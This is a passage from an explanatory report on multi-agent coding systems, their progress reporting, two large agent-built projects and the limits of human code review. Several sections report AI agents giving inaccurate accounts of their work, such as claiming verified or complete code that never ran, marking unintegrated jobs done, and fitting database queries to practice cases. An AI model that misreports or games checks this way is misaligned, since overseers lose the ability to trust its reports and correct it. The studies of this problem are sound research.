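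Replacing code can remove a bloated function, but old code often contains rules that nobody wrote down. Treude gives the example of a safeguard that a team added after a failure and never documented or tested. Agents working from the written requirements would leave it out, and the new version would pass its tests. In the online shop, the same could happen to the line that clears the cached price. Agents have made it much easier to read and rewrite a part of a program, but there is less evidence that they have made it easier to find out how the other parts depend on it.

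### Simple parts that disagree

Erosion doesn't measure whether parts agree. The function that stores a price and the function that updates many prices at once could each be five lines long with hardly any branches. A shop's software made of such functions would have an erosion score of 0 even if the functions didn't work together and customers still saw yesterday's price. Conversely, a 240-line `main` function might handle every option correctly.

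In the benchmark's own data, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with success at the next (−0.02). The number of lines was a better predictor, though still weak (−0.21). Measures of structure can also contradict each other. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two ways of organising a program, and the erosion score pointed in the opposite direction from the study's main structural comparison.

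Verbosity comes a little closer to measuring whether parts fit together, because two copies of a rule can become inconsistent. But it counts only copies that are written similarly. *More Code, Less Reuse* examines code that does the same job in a different way, which is harder to detect. If an agent built the shop's vouchers from scratch without looking at the discount codes, the two might share no similar lines, and neither score would show that they follow different rules on refunds.

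## Progress reports that the working software does not support

A developer who gives an agent one request can look at the result before asking for anything else. A system of agents that runs for days has to decide for itself what it has finished and what to do next, relying heavily on its own written records. If an agent records that a part works when it doesn't, later agents build on the mistake.

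### How a long-running system keeps track

An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a long project needs many sessions, connected only by the project's files. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that code shows what exists now but doesn't fully record why earlier agents made a change, which failures remain or which behaviour they have already checked.

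Most systems therefore keep a task list that marks each job as open, taken or done, and status files that describe the project's state for the next agent. Some add a judge agent that decides whether the work is finished or another round should start.

Suppose agents are building the online shop with nobody watching. One agent writes a rule that discount codes expire, tests the rule in isolation and marks the job as done on the task list, but the checkout never calls the rule. A planning agent reads the list and doesn't assign anyone else to work on expiry. Another agent adds an email that warns customers when a code is about to expire. A judge that reads only the list sees every job finished, while the shop still accepts expired codes.

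The false entry does more harm than the missing call because it leaves no agent with a reason to look at the checkout. Without the entry, some agent would probably have picked up the job and found the gap.

### A signup page with three evaluators

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, July 2026) measured how often an agent's account of its progress is wrong. An agent edited a website's signup pages to try to get more visitors to sign up. Each run lasted six rounds. In each round, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The system restored the previous version after a rejection.

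The visitors were simulated. A program calculated their chance of signing up based on whether the site had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent didn't know the formula. The researchers kept the program on a separate network and confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach it.

They compared three evaluators, with three runs each:

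- The agent's own report: the system accepted any change that the agent made and gave a reason for.
- A judge: a stronger model read the files, the latest edits and its own past decisions. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can put visitors off.
- The simulator: the system accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that reduced signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
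|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 10 | 95 | 77 |
| Judge | 9 of 18 | 4 | 100 | 87 |
| Simulator | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113 | 113 |

The signup figures are averages over the three runs, which started at about 33.

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them, so its reports were no help in telling which changes had worked. In one run, the agent raised signups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing steps and writing a clearer page. It then added features such as a customer's testimonial, and signups fell to 91, but the system's log recorded six improvements in a row.

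The zero for the simulator is true by definition, because that evaluator rejected any change that didn't raise signups. The judge's result is more informative. The judge was much stricter than the agent, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected three of the eight that helped. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but it had no way to know how these visitors would react. A real company might even agree with one of its apparent mistakes, which was to reject the removal of an email verification step because that would bring in unverified signups.

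Park and Choi then ran a task where the evaluators could see everything they needed. The pages had to meet five written requirements, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge now accepted no useless changes. When changes were accepted based only on the agent's own claims, half still achieved nothing, although these were harmless edits such as polishing the wording. Park and Choi conclude that an evaluator's access to the relevant facts matters more than its ability.

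They also tested whether the simulator helped by giving the agent better information. The agent averaged 110 when it learned only whether each change was accepted, compared with 113 when it also saw the signup numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from refusing harmful changes, though three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from seeing the numbers.

The study is small and tested only one agent model, using a formula that the researchers chose. If the formula had rewarded testimonials, fewer of the agent's changes would have done harm. The researchers also changed their definition of an error after registering a draft plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly no effect, and by that definition no evaluator made any errors on the signup task. Counting harmful changes makes more sense, and the paper discloses the switch, but the result is exploratory.

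The 44% figure doesn't apply to judging whether a program's parts fit together. The code doesn't contain visitors' reactions, but a judge that read enough of the shop's code could work out that the bulk update leaves old prices in the cache. However, the judge may never open the files with the relevant lines, and running the combined program is often more reliable.

The idea for the study came from a real web service, where an agent system ran for 61 rounds over six weeks. The system graded its own rounds on whether they produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 it evaluated. Meanwhile, signups, payments and visits were zero or flat. Noticing the stagnation didn't help, because that could also count as a new analysis. When the operators switched to an evaluator that checked real results, the agents turned from analysis to releasing changes. This is one anonymous case with no comparison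 group.

### Final reports in AgentSWE

A person who returns to a project after several hours may read only the agent's final report. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 61 such reports from *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. They compared each report with the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received.

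| The report said | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion. If the nine had been spread at random across all the reports, the chance of this would be about 2%. Some of the difference is expected, because a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could turn out false. Still, a manager could reasonably trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

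Four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents said that code worked or that the agent had verified it, but the final version of the code, or the relevant path through it, had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. One round after the grader had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100, Qwen3.6 called its web research agent complete and validated.

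In another report, GPT-5.5 described improvements it had made in a fourth round of work, but the benchmark had kept the version from the third round, which didn't contain them. A later agent that relied on the report would expect code that wasn't there.

The audit counts a report as unsupported only if the record contradicts it. A report can pass even if the software later fails the hidden tests, because it may have described the agent's own testing accurately. In 11 attempts to build a new agent, the final practice score was at least 90 out of 100, but the average score on hidden cases was 9.9. One of these programs had database queries written specifically for the two practice cases, and it failed all six hidden ones. A truthful report of the practice score would pass the audit in any of these attempts. The nine unsupported reports out of 61 are therefore only those that conflicted with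 evidence already on record, and the number that would have misled a customer could be much higher.

Some of the delivered programs also made false reports. In 13 of 33 attempts to add features to existing agents, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required types of output empty in every hidden case but still reported that its run was complete.

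A reviewer who only read the code would have had trouble spotting the failures. Wang and colleagues had a model grade the source code of the newly built agents without running it. Excluding those built by the weakest model, agents that scored zero in use averaged 44 for their code, and the rest averaged 46.

In Yan and colleagues' system, the agent that writes the code does not decide when the work is complete. A planner sets a small goal, a developer agent works on it, and a separate tester examines the result. The planner then works from the tester's findings. After three rounds, the system scored an average of 52% higher on three benchmarks than the same models and coding tools used alone. The system also adds planning and repeated attempts, so the separate tester may account for only part of the gain.

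### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026, Cursor published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, engineer Wilson Lin's account of an attempt to have agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin writes that the agents at first coordinated through a shared status file, where each claimed tasks. They held the file too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

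Cursor then divided the agents into roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin reported that new agents could still make "meaningful progress" and that hundreds of workers shared one branch with few conflicts. The company's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

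Two days later, a pseudonymous programmer tried to build it. The build failed with 34 compiler errors, as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The programmer went back through the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. The project had merged recent pull requests even though their automatic checks were failing, and Cursor had not named a version known to work.

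This is a clear case of the counts rising while the shared program did not build, but it is weaker evidence about the project's whole history. Nearly 30,000 commits had gone into the browser, and at the system's peak rate of about 1,000 an hour, 100 commits would take six minutes, though the last ones may have come more slowly. Cursor had published images of the browser displaying pages, so some version had presumably built, although the critic suspected that none ever had. The 34 errors may also have come from fewer than 34 mistakes, since renaming one widely used function can produce dozens of errors.

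By 19 January, Cursor had added build instructions and the program compiled. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, built it on his Mac and found that it rendered Google's home page and his own blog legibly and mostly correctly (Willison, 2026). The browser's tab had a garbled name, Google's buttons had the wrong style, and a huge plus sign floated beside one of them. He called the result very impressive.

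Lin later showed him the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that one agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. Lin said the company had never meant the browser for everyday use, and one of his colleagues told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

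Cursor had allowed the broken builds on purpose. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that when every commit had to be correct, a single typing error could stop the system. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix the same error and get in each other's way. So the company let agents commit code with small errors, which others usually fixed soon after. He says the number of errors stayed small and steady. He also suggests that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly repairs a copy of the program before release.

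If this explanation is right, the critic had looked at work in progress with no repaired copy alongside it. That fits how quickly the build started working. But Cursor published no error counts over time, so outsiders can't confirm that the error rate was steady. The approach also has a drawback that Lin doesn't discuss. While the shared version fails to compile, nobody can run it as a whole, so a fault like the outdated price stays hidden until the compiler errors are fixed.

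Some of the misfits were harder to fix than compiler errors. One agent needed a JavaScript engine before the others had finished theirs, so it brought in an existing one called QuickJS, and the project ended up with two. The agent apparently meant this as a stopgap, but until someone removes one of the engines, the browser has two systems for the same job, like a shop with both discount codes and vouchers. Lin also says that the first simple version, which had no JavaScript, had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and he blames the original instructions for this.

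A later run reorganised the code into many separate packages. The code started in what Lin calls a heavily broken state, and the agents got it working again in a few days. If that is typical, a broken build is a temporary problem. But code that compiles and runs can still have an unsuitable architecture, and agents can keep adding to such code for a long time, as they did with the first version.

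Lin also describes false claims of completion. His first attempt used a single agent, which often stopped and claimed success when it was far from finished. A later design also declared completion too early, with one agent responsible for planning, assigning, reviewing and merging the work and deciding when it was done. In the final design, workers send the planner a written report with their concerns and any departures from the plan, and the planner also looks at the latest code. Cursor had removed the judge by then, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

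### The same idea in 20,000 lines

The critic, a programmer who posts on the forum Hacker News as embedding-shape, then built a browser too, using one agent. The programmer set a three-day limit and allowed no outside libraries for Rust, the programming language both projects used. The result had about 20,000 lines of code, with 14,000 for the browser engine and Linux support and 6,000 for Windows and macOS support. Embedding-shape said the agent was Codex running GPT-5.2. Cursor's week-long run used the same model.

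Willison also tried this browser on his blog, which allows a rough comparison with Cursor's. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that everything was in the right place except for one missing image. Cursor's browser had repeated a closing quotation mark several times on the same blog. By then, Cursor's project had grown to about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as this browser had.

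Cursor's agents were attempting much more of the web's specifications, including JavaScript, and displaying one blog uses only a small part of them, so the difference in line counts doesn't make Cursor's browser 80 times as wasteful. The smaller project also had a person directing the agent throughout, and Cursor was mainly studying how to coordinate agents. Still, someone who knew only the line counts would have expected a far larger difference between what the two browsers displayed on Willison's screen. When a commenter called Imustaskforhelp raised the comparison, Willison replied that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of parallel agents were worthwhile.

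### Anthropic's C compiler

A project published a few weeks later involved closer checks on whether the whole program worked. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

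No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control tool made it choose another. The agents also kept progress files for their successors. The setup resembled the one that had failed at Cursor, except that each task had its own file, so agents did not have to wait for a shared one.

Progress files helped the agents find their way around, but Carlini put most of his effort into tests. He wrote that the check on the agents' work had to be "nearly perfect", or they would solve the wrong problem. He used three sources that did not depend on the agents' own opinion:

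- Existing test suites for C compilers, including one from GCC, a long-established compiler.
- Open-source programs such as the database SQLite, which the new compiler had to build.
- GCC itself, as a source of correct results.

GCC became essential when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel. The kernel is one huge program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If that kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agent gave GCC more of the files until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug.

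This was still not enough to find every fault. Some pairs of files failed together although each file worked separately, so the agents needed another search to identify those pairs. Parallel changes can interfere in the same way, but these were files for the compiler to translate, not changes to the compiler.

The finished compiler could build a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor. It could also build SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

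The compiler could not fully replace GCC. It failed on some projects, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. It relied on GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code on one processor family, and its own tools for the last steps of producing a program were still buggy.

Near the end of the project, the agents' new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration with stricter rules, so that new commits couldn't break existing code. These rules could block a faulty commit, but they couldn't produce a version of the new feature that left the old ones working. He tried hard to fix several of the remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed, and he took the frequent breakage as a sign that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. The agents had also written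 the same functions more than once, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

### Browser and compiler compared

The browser and compiler projects differed more clearly in how they handled changes that failed a check than in whether agents had outside help. Cursor let such changes in and counted on a later agent to fix them, while Carlini eventually kept them out. The evidence doesn't support the claim that outside tests alone explain why the compiler worked and the browser failed to build, because Cursor's agents had outside help too, including the official web specifications and reference images to compare with their own screenshots. They also had the Rust compiler, which would have reported the 34 errors to any agent that ran it.

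Even that difference can't explain the results by itself. The projects also used different models and very different numbers of agents, and Carlini wanted a working compiler while Cursor wanted to see how many agents could work at once. To find out how much strict checks help, someone would have to run the same agents on the same project several times, with and without the checks.

These cases show that agents can very quickly add code to a shared program that doesn't compile, and that they can also write 100,000 lines that work together well enough to build Linux. The cases don't show how often either happens. Both companies sell coding agents and chose which experiments to publish, and the browser drew close attention partly because its announcement was so popular. Both projects date from early 2026, and newer models might do better.

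Browsers and C compilers are also unusually easy to check. Like the Linux utilities that agents rebuilt from manuals, they have detailed public documentation, and agents can compare their results with those of established programs such as GCC. The online shop has no such program to compare against. If its agents record that discount codes expire, someone has to try an expired code at the checkout to find out whether they do.

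## How much human reviewers can check

The developer's review is likely the last chance to notice that the online shop's checkout accepts expired codes before the change reaches customers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey in which 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. How well these reviews protect customers depends on how long people can spend on each change and whether the problem is visible in the change.

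### Review hours and queues

Suppose the shop's developers together have 40 hours a week for review, and a careful review takes half an hour. They can check 80 changes a week. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median reviewer at a large software company spends 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. At that rate, 40 hours of review takes about four to seven people.

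If agents raise the number of changes to 100 a week, the team can keep reviewing as carefully as before and let the queue grow by 20 changes a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half weeks before anybody opens it. To keep up, the team could cut each review from 30 minutes to 24, or find ten more hours a week for review, though those hours would probably come out of the same developers' other work.

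A long review queue can itself cause parts not to fit together. If the team reviews and merges changes in order, it merges 200 others between the day an agent finishes a change and the day somebody reads it. By then the program is at least slightly different from the one the agent wrote the change for.

Shorter reviews create more work later. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that produces more code at first but has longer review queues six months later, as people find faults that need fixing. Each fix is another change to review. If hurried reviews let through five extra faults a week, the shop's team will eventually have 105 changes to check instead of 100, and less than 23 minutes for each.

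### What a single change shows

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because a reviewer usually looks at one change at a time and a misfit involves two. In the outdated price example, the cache and the bulk update are each correct in the version of the program that their reviewer sees. Another half hour on either would not reveal the clash unless the reviewer knew about the other change.

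She has a better chance if the cache has already merged, but the bulk update doesn't mention the cache, so she has to remember it or go looking for it. Checking every pair of changes isn't practical either. The 100 changes form 4,950 pairs, and even at one minute a pair, checking them would take over 82 hours, about twice the team's weekly review time.

One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the usual way of viewing mail. The team realised this only after merging the change. Another developer's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging them would do.

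In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the program's architecture and how far any damage could spread. And 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. The survey's sponsor benefits if people think human review is inadequate, so these figures call for some caution, but they fit what Newman's interviewees described.

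### Firms that adopted agents

The best evidence on what happens to review at ordinary companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data link code on GitHub to issues, which are requests that teams record in the task tracker Jira. A team marks an issue as resolved once the work is running in the live product, so resolved issues are closer to finished features than merged pull requests are.

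The economists used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting agents at different times. Suppose firm A adopts in March, firm B in September and firm C never. Between February and June, A's pull requests rise by 35% while those at B and C rise by 10%. The estimated effect is the difference, 25 percentage points. B can be compared with A until it adopts agents in September. The design averages many such comparisons, which remove the effect of anything that influences all the firms alike, such as a holiday or a software boom.

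This works only if the adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as the others. Chen and Stratton argue that they probably would have, because the adoption date depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, and those times vary for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth. That is reasonable, but a firm that rushes approval may also be about to start a big project or set higher targets.

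The paper has two recent versions. The November results below come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a software writer's account of the update.

| Change after adopting agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
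| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |

The August figure for review time comes from *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study. The November figure is the time from submitting a pull request to its approval, and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

The firms may have finished slightly more work, even though the rise wasn't significant. The August estimate was slightly positive, and the data were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 12%, which is about half the increase in pull requests. Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become larger, which would hide real growth. They trained a model to predict how long an issue would take an engineer to resolve, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

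The November estimate of 13.7% is above the limit set in the August version. The later data cover five more months and a different set of firms, so the higher estimate may reflect more useful agents or just the change in sample. Either way, it is no longer safe to say that agents leave the amount of finished work unchanged. In the November data, pull requests still rose more than twice as much as resolved issues, just as commits outpaced releases in the GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues.

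### More drafts and more returns

Chen and Stratton explain the gap with a model in which agents affect both how much code developers submit and how good it is. More submissions mean more to review. If the submissions are also worse, each one takes longer to review, and the two effects multiply.

A simpler formula than theirs is enough to show this:

changes finished per week = H / (t × r)

A team can finish H/(t × r) changes a week, where H is its weekly review hours, t is the hours each review takes, and r is the average number of reviews a change needs before it merges. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer formally requested changes nearly doubled from 13%. Suppose each returned change needs exactly one more review of the same length. At 13%, r is 1.13, and a team with 40 review hours and half-hour reviews can finish 71 changes a week. At 25%, r is 1.25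 and the team can finish only 64, although its reviewers work just as fast and more changes are arriving.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, adds that pull requests did not get larger, which it says suggests that reviewers were objecting to poorer drafts and not just longer ones. The article also notes that some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages. According to Woodruff, one engineer interviewed by the economists described a company that now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code, after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would slow reviews and could lead to more change requests, even if drafts were as good as before.

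Reviewers are also not interchangeable. One junior engineer in the study could produce many commits quickly, but only one senior colleague, who looked at the work about once a week, was allowed to approve them. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Suppose 25 of the shop's 100 weekly changes affect the checkout, and the one developer who understands it has eight hours for review, enough to check 16 of them. The checkout queue then grows by nine changes each week, even if her colleagues have time to spare. They could review the rest, but they would be less likely to notice a change that conflicts with something elsewhere in the checkout.

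The November version estimates that the firms shifted effort towards review, with coding labour falling by 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%. If the labour and pull request figures are both totals for the same firms, review labour per pull request rose by about 6% (1.434/1.357 ≈ 1.06). Time to approval rose much more, by 56.1%, but it includes time when nobody is looking at the change, so the longer reviews are not good evidence that people read each change much more closely. The small rise in labour per change is also evidence against the idea that reviewers at these firms gave up and approved everything.

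Chen and Stratton also used their model to project the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five years is a long time to project a technology that changes this quickly, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But Woodruff makes the good point that managers might respond to these projections by reducing review time, either by making changes smaller and easier to understand or by letting people approve them without reading them. A company's figures for time to approval would look the same in both cases.

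### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the same company. The survey ran from late July to late August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses, about 9% of those invited. The researchers did the work at Microsoft and do not name the company they studied.

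The table shows some of the problems that reviewers reported. The last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding and leave out reviewers who saw no change.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
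| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The code repeated something that already existed | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The code broke conventions of architecture or style | 33% | 33% | 34% |

A change's author used to be a second source of knowledge about how it fitted in with the rest of the software. One interviewee described asking authors why they hadn't done something differently and being told that the AI wrote it that way and they left it. Another said that a colleague's track record no longer helps in deciding how closely to read a change, so every change needs the scrutiny once given to an intern's.

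Of the problems in the table, repeated code is the closest to the example of a shop with both discount codes and vouchers. More reviewers thought it had become more common than thought it had become less common, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). There was no sign of a change in how often code broke conventions. Reviewers also said that the same kinds of mistake now recurred across pull requests somewhat less often. The interviewees, who had heavier loads and in some cases older code, had complained that such mistakes recurred more often.

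Most reviewers (71%) said their attention had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This shift could help them catch parts that don't fit together, because a reviewer who isn't looking for typing errors has more time to ask whether the shop already has something like vouchers. But respondents also tended to say that authors now discuss a design with them less before submitting it. A reviewer may first learn of the voucher system when it is finished and harder to object to.

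AI review tools have not obviously made it easier for reviewers to keep up. At this company, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review. Most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster, but people who used it were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up and, if anything, had slightly more difficulty. The interviews suggest that people turn to the tools because they are overloaded, so this doesn't show that the tools cause the difficulty or fail to reduce it. To find out, the company would have to compare similar reviewers with and without the tools. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

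LeadDev asked more directly about understanding in its survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom answered every part. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked about their understanding of AI-generated code, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, so their review adds little to what continuous integration has already done.

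All of this evidence comes from what people remember and believe about their reviews, and a reviewer's worry or confidence may not match how much they miss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, found that most reviewers reported more pull requests and more low-effort ones from newcomers using AI, but these are also self-reports.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

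The ideal experiment would give reviewers the same changes with the same planted faults, vary how much time they have or how many changes are waiting, and count the faults they find. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on agent-written code. Some related studies deal with where reviewers look. Newman and colleagues cite *First come first served* by Fregnan and colleagues (2022), on how a file's position affects its review, and *Deep learning-based code reviews* by Tufano and colleagues (2025). Newman and colleagues conclude that steering reviewers' attention may make them worse at finding defects by themselves. This matters for tools that highlight risky lines, but we can't tell from it how many more faults a reviewer misses in 24 minutes than in 30.

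*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from records of real reviews. The study followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents in public projects during 2025, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
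| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines also became rarer, falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so easier changes are unlikely to explain this. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

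Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: after approving many sound changes, reviewers check less carefully. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, whereas reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents could have kept reading just as carefully.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mostly when something is wrong, so better code would also raise approvals and reduce comments. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but the two rise together for each person and are hard to separate in seven months. Reviewers objected less, but the study can't show whether the code had fewer problems.

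At the company where a target had doubled merged pull requests, He and colleagues found that automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and that a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. This also fits either explanation, since a person may have nothing to add if an automated reviewer has already made the obvious comments.

In the public projects examined in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. But such data counts a one-word approval as a review, and the paper acknowledges that its measures may not reflect the depth of a review.

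### Two readings of the same change requests

Yu and colleagues found that formal change requests halved, while Chen and Stratton found that they nearly doubled. Both can be right, because Yu and colleagues followed individuals who were getting used to agents' pull requests in public projects, while Chen and Stratton compared whole companies before and after agents arrived. A company's rate of change requests could jump when agents' pull requests start arriving, then fall gradually as each reviewer gets used to them.

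It is less clear what the rise at companies means for the finished software. After reading the study, Woodruff withdrew a claim he had made the day before, that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by approving it with little scrutiny. He now interprets the rise to mean that reviewers are catching poor drafts and sending them back, which would make the slow queue a sign that the safeguard works. The pessimistic interpretation is that reviewers with more to check are also letting more poor drafts through.

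Change requests can't settle this because they show only the faults that reviewers caught, not the ones they missed. In every case in the invented figures below, the share of changes sent back doubles from 13% to 26% after agents arrive. The figures are simplified by assuming that reviewers send back only faulty changes.

| Case | Changes | With a fault | Sent back | Missed | Share of faults caught |
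|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| After, reviewers catch more | 120 | 38 | 31 | 7 | 82% |
| After, reviewers equally good | 120 | 48 | 31 | 17 | 65% |
| After, reviewers overloaded | 120 | 62 | 31 | 31 | 50% |

In the third case, both readings are partly true. The reviewers are as good as ever at catching faults, but the number they catch and the number they miss have both more than doubled.

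Counts of known bugs give some support to the optimistic reading. The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. He and colleagues found no rise in reversals or later fixes either. An earlier vendor study by Faros AI, which *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites, found 98% more merged pull requests at teams that used AI heavily, but only 9% more bugs. If missed faults had more than doubled, as in the last two cases, these figures should show some sign of it.

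Bug reports reveal some types of fault better than others. An outdated price can go unreported for a long time, and a second voucher system may never lead to a bug report. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are not the same as outages. The evidence therefore suggests that review has not collapsed at these companies, at least for faults that people notice quickly. It is much weaker for parts that don't fit together, which were hard for reviewers to see even before agents arrived.

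### Counting what reviewers miss

A company could learn more from records it already has. It could trace each fault to the change that introduced it, then look up how long the review took, how many other changes were waiting and whether the reviewer knew that part of the program. If changes reviewed in busy weeks have more faults than similar changes reviewed in quiet weeks, overload is the likely cause. The company could also separate faults that lay inside one change from those that arose only from two together, and sort change requests the same way. Few companies could do this right away, though. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach users, and 24% said it keeps no review measures.

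Tracing works only for faults that somebody eventually finds. A team can estimate the rest by having two people review the same changes independently. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If her 10 are also half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the two found 16, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. It will be too low if some faults can't be seen from the change under review, because neither reviewer will list them.

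Planted faults avoid that problem, because the team knows how many there are. It could add some to a sample of changes, vary at random how many changes each reviewer receives, and, before the code merges, remove any faults that nobody caught. Most planted faults, such as a discount taken off twice, would probably sit inside a single change. To test whether reviewers notice parts that don't fit together, the team would have to split a fault across two changes, for example by putting a price cache in one and a bulk price update in the other, and see whether anyone asks what happens to the cached price.

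## Ways to detect misfits without reading every change

Reviewers usually see one change at a time, but a computer can combine the price cache and the bulk price update in one program and run it. The hard part is choosing which tests to run and which of the many possible combinations of changes to run them on.

### Merge queues

A merge queue combines changes automatically. Suppose changes A, B and C are waiting to join the shop's codebase, in that order. The queue tests A on the current program, B on the program plus A, and C on the program plus A and B. If B fails, the queue removes it and retests C without it.

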